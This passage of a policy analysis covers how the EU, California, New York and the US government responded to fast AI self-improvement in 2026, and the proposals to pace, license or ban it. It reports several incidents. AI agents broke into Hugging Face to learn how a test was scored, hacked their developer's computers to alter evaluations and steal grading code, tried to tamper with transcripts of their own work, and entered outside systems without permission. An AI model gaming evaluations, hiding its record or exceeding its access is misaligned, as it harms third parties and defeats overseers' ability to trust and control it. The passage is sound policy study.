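If the Act does apply, officials could learn a lot. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of serious risk. Signatories must report how they have used each model to develop others, and outline how they will improve it over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. But Kwon and Casper point out that companies must submit these detailed reports only when they place a model on the market. They conclude that for a purely internal model, officials would mainly receive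 a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with recital 97, because a company whose internal use counts as placing a model on the market should have to submit the full report.

The American laws address internal use explicitly but require less information about it. Companies must review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). Kwon and Casper object that officials get summaries without the underlying data and cannot check them independently.

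A more basic problem is the limited range of risks the summaries must cover. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping human control. A tenfold acceleration in AI research does not by itself meet this definition. A company could therefore report accurately on every risk the law names without revealing how fast its research was going, unless it decided that the speed made one of those risks more likely.

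Incident reports have a similar limitation, because they would not cover rapid progress without an accident. In California, companies must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents, which tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work, might meet that description.

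California also protects whistleblowers, but its new protections apply only to employees whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents. A researcher outside that role who noticed that progress had become alarmingly fast might have to rely on the state's older, general whistleblower law. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's act adds no equivalent protection. It does require large developers to register, so the state will know which companies are covered, but not what systems they use internally. Registration is probably of limited use, because officials already know who the leading companies are.

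Timing may also become a problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March it may be a very different system, even though the company considered each change too small to report. If AI progress sped up tenfold, the three months between summaries would bring as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace.

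### Writing rules that can change

The history of the AI Act supports the view that early rules become outdated. If the EU had passed the 2021 proposal quickly, the law would have had no rules for general-purpose models. Thresholds based on computing power become outdated too. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with too little computing power to reach either the EU's threshold or the American one, although the model scored about as well as Grok 4. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2024. But the thresholds still seem to cover the companies closest to automating AI research, which train their leading models with far more computing power than Moonshot used.

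A government that waits for the technology to settle before passing any reporting law may not learn that a rapid acceleration has begun. It may be better to pass general duties early and let officials fill in the details. SB 53 partly does this by requiring companies to write their own safety frameworks and fining those that violate them. A company can update its framework as fast as its technology changes, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. However, each company decides how strict its framework is, so one with a weak framework could comply fully.

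Legislators also made some of the definitions easier to revise. In the EU, the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law, and can also designate models below it. California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

For internal deployment, Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to decide which systems to cover. One is to look at what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This approach matches the danger well but depends on companies describing their systems honestly. The other is to set a threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally, which is easier to check but could catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. They think regulators could demand the underlying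 test results under either approach while protecting trade secrets, as banking, nuclear and drug regulators already do.

New York may be able to make some of these repairs without another statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended RAISE Act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules. Once the act takes effect in January 2027, the regulator could perhaps define "extensive" internal use, or require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI systems.

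## American government action, April to December 2026

California took nearly a year to pass SB 53, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. The White House moved faster in 2026. Eight months after an Anthropic model alarmed officials, six companies agreed on a date for hiring outside safety auditors. This is probably the fastest series of government responses to AI so far, but none of the commitments legally binds the companies.

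### The June executive order

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) links a shift in the Trump administration's approach to AI to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, it became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026).

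Officials drafted an order asking companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them more widely. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing. Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before it was due. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some in the industry wanted to cut the review period from 90 days to 14.

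Trump signed a revised order on June 2, with a 30-day window. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The industry's objections therefore delayed the order by only 12 days, but they shortened the government's window with each new model by two thirds. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, because the government would still decide which models the scheme covered.

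The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a review that works roughly like this:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
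4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, not before public release as press accounts described, so the government could have it for considerably longer before the public does. But the timetable depends on a planned release, so the 30 days would never begin for a model that a company kept for internal deployment. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so the government could run them without learning how much AI research a model was doing.

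The order set firm deadlines for federal agencies but none for companies. Agencies had 30 days to start securing their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and 60 days, until August 1, to design the tests and the review. Under another clause, nothing in the review section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The clause does not prevent Congress from granting the power to impose such requirements, or a later president from using such a power under some other law, so it is narrower than the ban Defense One takes it to be. Still, officials had gained no new standing authority over AI developers by the end of June.

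They were also short of staff. The order told the government's personnel office to expand hiring of security specialists through the Tech Force, a recruiting program launched in December 2025. Defense One reports that the program had brought in 10 employees by late May.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 49 days after Trump signed the order, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

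According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), on July 19 five agents also broke into the company's own research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and took private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

The June order would probably not have prevented any of this, because the damage happened during a test and the order's review focuses on releases. Its section on crime also fits the case poorly, because it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and here the agents seem to have chosen the target themselves.

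Other companies then reported incidents of their own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed an incident. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) also names Google and says the affected systems included those of government agencies.

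The public warning came on July 21, but OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the attack, *The New York Times* reported on September 29. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, executives pressed for faster testing in the company emails behind that report, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. A response lag measured from July therefore leaves out the months when only the company knew there was a problem.

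By late September the White House was under pressure at home and abroad. Employees of AI companies had signed a letter about their industry, and members of Congress had introduced bills to restrict it. On September 21, according to AFP, more than 20 governments, including Germany's and Canada's, said developers should have to submit their most capable models to tests and outside review. The United States did not sign the declaration, nor did Britain, China, France or Russia.

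### The accord of September 29

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea for the White House's pledge to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that it started with a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg was sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg later discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. About a week after the dinner, Trump and six company leaders signed it at a White House lunch.

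The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI, is less than 400 words long. Companies that train and deploy frontier models promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
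- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks. It includes no commitment on automated AI research, although the monitoring during training could reveal relevant information before a model's release, which is earlier than California's law requires a public report.

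The signers were Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft's missing signature matters more than it would if the company only built its own models, because it also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

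Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalties and, as signed, no dates. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Musk described the arrangement as executives "grading each other's homework". But the accord's last paragraph says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

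Johnson told reporters that Congress had not already done so because the legislative ideas in an earlier report by a House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and because consensus was "elusive". Johnson, who largely decides what the House votes on, was describing the pacing problem. His explanation was also convenient, because the president, a member of his own party, opposes federal AI legislation.

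Asilomar is the obvious precedent for an industry leader drafting rules for its own industry. NIH could withhold money from laboratories that ignored the biologists' statement, but so far nobody has a similar power over companies that ignore the accord.

### Dates for the promises

The administration set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It first met on October 15, which was 16 days after the signing. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Automated AI research could fit under the third subject,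 though the task force did not name it.

On December 3 the task force met the six companies again and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

| Promise in the accord | What each company will do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
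| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. Each company sets its own standards, and auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having standards by the end of January but only "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then.

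A larger gap is that the accord never defines an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it leaves open who is qualified, what counts as independent and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. An auditor who checked only that Knight Capital had a trading limit, for example, would have missed that the limit could not block an order. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound.

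The intervals look like this.

| Date | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order | 12 days after the canceled signing |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the break-in | 49 days after the order |
| September 29 | Accord | 70 days after the disclosure |
| October 15 | Task force first meets | 16 days after the accord |
| December 3 | Companies agree on dates | 65 days after the accord |
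| December 31 | Auditors due | 93 days after the accord |
| January 31, 2027 | Minimum standards due | 124 days after the accord |

The date for hiring auditors falls 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The stock-market pauses of 2010 are a better comparison than an OSHA standard, which takes far longer but is hardly the same kind of measure. The SEC had the pauses running five weeks after the flash crash, half the time it took to get the accord, and every exchange had to obey them. If a measure counts as being in force only when companies must comply with it, the federal response to the Hugging Face break-in had not arrived by December 5, 137 days after the disclosure.

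Models improved a good deal in the meantime. In the December report that recalls Mythos's April result, the UK institute says two newer OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, models went from beating the institute's small network to beating its hardest one in about the time the US government took to go from its first alarm to setting a date for hiring auditors.

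### Lawsuits and local votes

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 118 days after the disclosure. The state's central claim is that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Duball reports that a nonprofit and a law firm had already filed a class action accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud law. They argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense.

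That argument raises the most important legal question in these cases, which is whether a company is responsible for what its agents do unprompted. Laws against hacking were written for people who intend to break in. If courts hold companies responsible, every frontier developer will have a strong reason to contain its agents, even without a new statute. If they don't, legislatures will have to pass new laws. An answer could take years because appeals are slow, and the technology will have changed by the time they end.

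Even before a judgment, a lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which neither the June order nor the accord allows. It can also worry investors. According to Duball, Anthropic's stock-market prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and conceded that more autonomous systems could do more harm.

On November 3, voters decided local measures that mainly concerned data centers rather than self-improving AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 data center measures in 10 states. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways, so a few dozen towns may have put firmer limits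 on AI companies than the White House did.

Those limits apply only to buildings, however. Opponents were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A company that loses a vote in one town can try another town, and Trump suggested in September that continued opposition would push data centers overseas or elsewhere. Blocking new sites could slow the growth of computing power over several years, but it would not affect research that runs on chips already installed. Still, the votes show that the public can constrain the industry through offices that Washington doesn't control. According to Trump, the companies had already agreed at the September lunch to reduce local opposition by giving more money to schools or helping to lower energy costs.

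### What the companies changed

OpenAI's behavior changed the most visibly. On September 28, the day before the accord, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman also postponed the company's stock-market listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence. The postponement was a real sacrifice because the company needs enormous amounts of capital.

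The accord can't have had much influence on these decisions, because OpenAI had stopped the rollout before anyone signed. Embarrassment over the break-in, the threat of lawsuits and the prospect of stricter laws are likelier causes. The White House may have added to the pressure, but Trump promised that same day never to "stifle" the technology.

OpenAI also launched products that day designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. So the company became more careful about particular models while continuing to build the kind of autonomous system that had caused the trouble.

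The accord required little new of Anthropic. METR's staff had begun assessing the company from the inside before the signing, with access to internal data that the accord does not guarantee to any auditor. Amodei has called for slower development across the industry, but the accord he signed does not address the pace of development. No company has agreed, as a result of the government's actions, to slow its AI research or to tell officials what share of that research AI systems now do.

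The accord and the December meeting did add dates that outsiders can check. Before December 3, a company could say it was working on an audit, but from January 1 reporters will be able to ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is.

### Quick cooperation or promises without sanctions

On a generous reading, a voluntary accord was probably the only alternative to nothing in September, because Congress was at an impasse. The companies could agree within about a week, add dates two months later and revise the arrangement whenever the technology changes, without waiting for OSHA-style hearings. A statute's definitions might well have been out of date by the time it was ready, as the EU's first draft was.

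Voluntary promises can also become more binding over time. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer who spoke to AFP, doubted that self-regulation would solve the problem but thought such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while demands for regulation are growing. If a company publicly breaks a promise, its critics, and perhaps a court, can hold that specific breach against it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue firms that deceive consumers about their own practices. But Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

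Barbry also asked who will punish a company that doesn't comply. The companies wrote much of the accord, and will choose their auditors and set their own standards. An audit may reveal a dangerous fault, but no official has a duty to act on it, and the accord doesn't require the company to publish it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

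Another problem with the June review is that the public can't see its rules. On September 9 Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework that agencies had drawn up under the order. The signers ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret, but argued that a process known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. They also argued that Congress could not sensibly write a law without knowing what the executive branch was already doing.

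The groups also warned that the framework included a power to deny the public access to new models. This is exaggerated, judging by the text of the order, because a developer can decline to take part. Cooksey reports a similar fear in the industry, that a voluntary system will become mandatory. Critics who want more regulation and companies that want less are both guessing what the framework might become, partly because they can't read it.

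There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified. Publishing them would help attackers and let companies train their models to get a particular result. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly. Atomic secrecy after 1945 also began by protecting dangerous facts, but it eventually kept information from many of the responsible officials.

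So far the events are compatible with both readings, because the companies have mostly promised things they were willing to do anyway. A better test would be how a company responds when an official or an auditor asks for something it doesn't want to give. The closest case so far is a reported NSA request that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The New York Times* reported the request in early December, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

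Their reply, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), announced no pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. So the government appears to have got some of the secrecy it wanted but no public commitment to stop. The request concerned research itself, before any release, and came from an agency with unusual expertise in the subject. Few other parts of the government could judge a company's unpublished AI research as well.

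It isn't clear that the companies should have agreed to more. At the December 3 meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that the findings should be disclosed carefully. But she thought slowing the research would be a mistake, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA's export controls failed for a similar reason in the 1990s. This time the agency may have a better chance of gaining a few months, since far fewer organizations can run the models that made the discoveries, but it would have to rely on the companies' goodwill.

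## Proposals to slow, license or ban automated AI research

An official who wanted to slow automated AI research would now have to rely on companies' goodwill, as the NSA did when it asked two companies to pause their cryptography research. Since the summer of 2026, employees, executives, legislators and heads of government have proposed ways to change that. Their proposals range from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research to a permanent ban.

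### What the employees asked for

The best-known appeal came from employees of the frontier developers, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, including those of senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The total later passed 1,300. The signers wanted the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Deliberate pacing means controlling the speed of frontier AI development, and differs from the pacing problem.

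The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. They left open when one would be necessary, who would decide, and what would happen to a company that refused. This vagueness probably helped the letter attract so many signatures.

The signatories were still a small minority of the companies' staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn figures for company size. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Many employees do no AI research, so the share of researchers may have been higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also came round to the idea after the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling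 a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

### An if-then rule

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, tried to turn the letter into something officials could carry out. Its version of deliberate pacing works like this:

1. Officials specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm.
2. They set a threshold for each, based on careful analysis.
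3. If a company crosses a threshold, the government encourages it to move computing power and staff to other work.

The other work could be serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes models safer and society more resilient. IFP doesn't think the current level of automation justifies starting any of this. It wants CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to write guidelines with the companies in advance, so nobody has to improvise during an emergency.

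The design partly responds to people who fear losing the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. A company would keep its chips running, and more of them would do work that customers want. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does now, as long as jumps like the one to Claude Mythos Preview did not come every day. But a cure that needed a more capable model would arrive later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favors slowing down even though his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterward.

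IFP also argues that people who disagree about the future could still agree on thresholds. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever speed up tenfold gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. That seems right if the thresholds stay fixed, but skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor worry that controls will tighten with each technical advance.

The third step is the weakest. Under IFP's guidelines, crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources, whereas a stock-market circuit breaker stops trading without anyone's consent. IFP also relies on incentives but doesn't say how large they would be. A company that believed it was months from automating all of its research might turn down a very generous offer.

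### The proposals side by side

Most of the other proposals would give someone the power to compel a company. The table lists domestic measures roughly from mildest to strictest, then two international ones.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | A new frontier model | Anthropic | None | 14 days | Announced November 30, 2026 |
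| Amodei's outline for a law | A significantly more capable model | A government agency | Government can block training, internal use or release | 60–90 days at first | An essay, not a bill |
| California's SB 27 | A change to a frontier model; heavy research spending | The state's emergency office | Daily fines | Not yet set | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Government can block a model | Not specified | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised revisions |
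| AI Kill Switch Act | Unacceptable risk to the public or national security | Department of Homeland Security | Order to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Depends on the order | Announced in July 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | A model that improves itself or alters its own controls | A new licensing agency | Criminal penalties | Until safeguards exist and the agency approves | Planned as of September 29, 2026 |
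| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence, or traits that may lead to it | A new cabinet department | Ban; no release without approval | Permanent ban; pause until rules exist | Introduced in September 2026; not law |
| Statement by heads of government | Capability thresholds | Perhaps a new international institution | None | Open-ended | Published September 21, 2026 |
| AI Futures Project's plan | None; starts at once | The US government, then a treaty | Left to the treaty | Many years | A think tank's proposal |

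### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly behaved agents might do once they were more capable. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

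Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed the most concrete mechanism, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the industry's usual name for AI that builds better AI. The limit is one of the principles for a federal law set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

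A fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow and a much larger one once it speeds up. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, a company's newest model would at first be about 1.6 times as efficient as the three-month-old one doing its research. By the tenth doubling, efficiency would double nearly four times in three months and the gap would be about 13-fold, except that the wait would have slowed the loop long before then. In Ord's terms, the law would set a minimum generation time. A regulator could apply it without measuring the speed of research, which is a considerable advantage given how widely METR's estimates for Anthropic varied.

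The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has modeled the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which probably overstates the delay.

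Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Lifland estimates that a two-week wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says this freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. But its other research continued, so in Lifland's model that delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

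The gap between 14 days and 90 also shows why voluntary pacing tends to be weak. A company that waits alone falls behind those that don't, even if they would all prefer that everyone wait. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Anthropic shape the rules at all. When its chief executive called for a slower race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection applies most strongly to a pause, which would freeze every company in its current position. A waiting period would hurt the leader at least as much as anyone, since the company with the newest models has the most to gain from using them immediately. Mandatory audits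 are more likely to favor Anthropic, because large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones and Anthropic already has evaluators inside.

### California's cap on research computing

On December 7, within a week of Amodei's essay, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would require a waiting period, an idea the AI Futures Project had been writing about since August. The bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has the state's attorney general as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker expects it to cover the five companies moving fastest. It would also cap the share of computing power that a company may use for frontier AI research, but it does not yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap.

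The cap would slow research immediately, while the wait would matter most after companies had automated it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could adjust both every quarter. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill might, on an optimistic view, provide about a year of extra time. They advised one of its sponsors but are also frank about its faults.

The worst loophole is an exemption for small models. The limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do its research with a model trained with slightly fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched Grok 4, is already below the threshold. As algorithms improve, the exempt models will get better, and the exemption could make the wait almost useless.

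Companies could also exploit how the bill counts computing power, because each developer would choose how to measure it. Startups could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer. Fines could be as high as $1 million a day for each violation or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. Unless that percentage is substantial, some companies might simply pay the fines.

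The timetable is very ambitious but may still be too slow. The cap and the wait would start on April 1, 2027, less than four months after the bill's introduction, whereas SB 53 took almost a year. Independent checks on the companies' figures would not begin until October 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the odds at about even that AI able to replace top AI researchers will exist by May 2027. If it arrives then, the state would mostly have to rely on the companies' own figures for the next 17 months.

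### The power to say stop

Other proposals would let officials halt a particular model. The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, became public on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow, suspend or shut down models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue would have to keep the technical ability to obey.

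This is the clearest attempt to create standing authority, since officials could act without waiting for Congress. It also carries the clearest danger of abuse, because "unacceptable risk" could mean almost anything, and an administration might threaten a company with a shutdown for criticizing it or declining a contract.

Anthropic took the opposite approach in a bill it circulated privately in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and evaluators would have needed no license. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws, though the company called that wording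 "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei's November outline goes further on both points. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models, and officials could block training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can prevent disputes, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature to settle them. I expect the sequence of steps to matter more than the wording. If officials must persuade a court first, a company can continue its work during the case. An order that takes effect at once and goes to a court within days would delay the company only briefly if it was mistaken. Courts objected to the encryption export rules partly because nobody could get a refusal reviewed.

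### Licenses and bans

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed the Human Control Over AI Act, though he had not yet introduced it at the end of September. According to a summary described by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the work. The agency would also license the training and release of frontier models, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing one.

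It is hard to define when a model improves itself. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a broad definition would outlaw much of the company's daily work. A company could evade a narrow definition by having an employee approve each step without really checking it. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on a model's age instead of how independently it works.

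Khanna's criminal penalties would be easier to apply. They would cover employees who disable safeguards, logging or shutdown switches, and those who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. A prosecutor could prove that someone disabled logging without having to define self-improvement.

The most far-reaching proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Work on advanced AI would stop until the department issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

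According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban traits it treats as precursors to superintelligence, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban would cover existing systems, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he welcomes the prospect of medical breakthroughs, but a ban on any system capable of deception might leave few advanced models legal. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously, wanted a more measured approach.

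The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The narrower ban would drop some of the bill's most sweeping language but would still have to define self-improvement.

### What a regulator would have to measure

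A waiting period requires a regulator to know when a company finished a model and what it then did with it. Almost every other design requires much more. IFP lists the figures that would help:

- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed, compared with those that people designed;
- which tasks companies delegate to AI, and how often a person reviews or corrects the work;
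- how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one;
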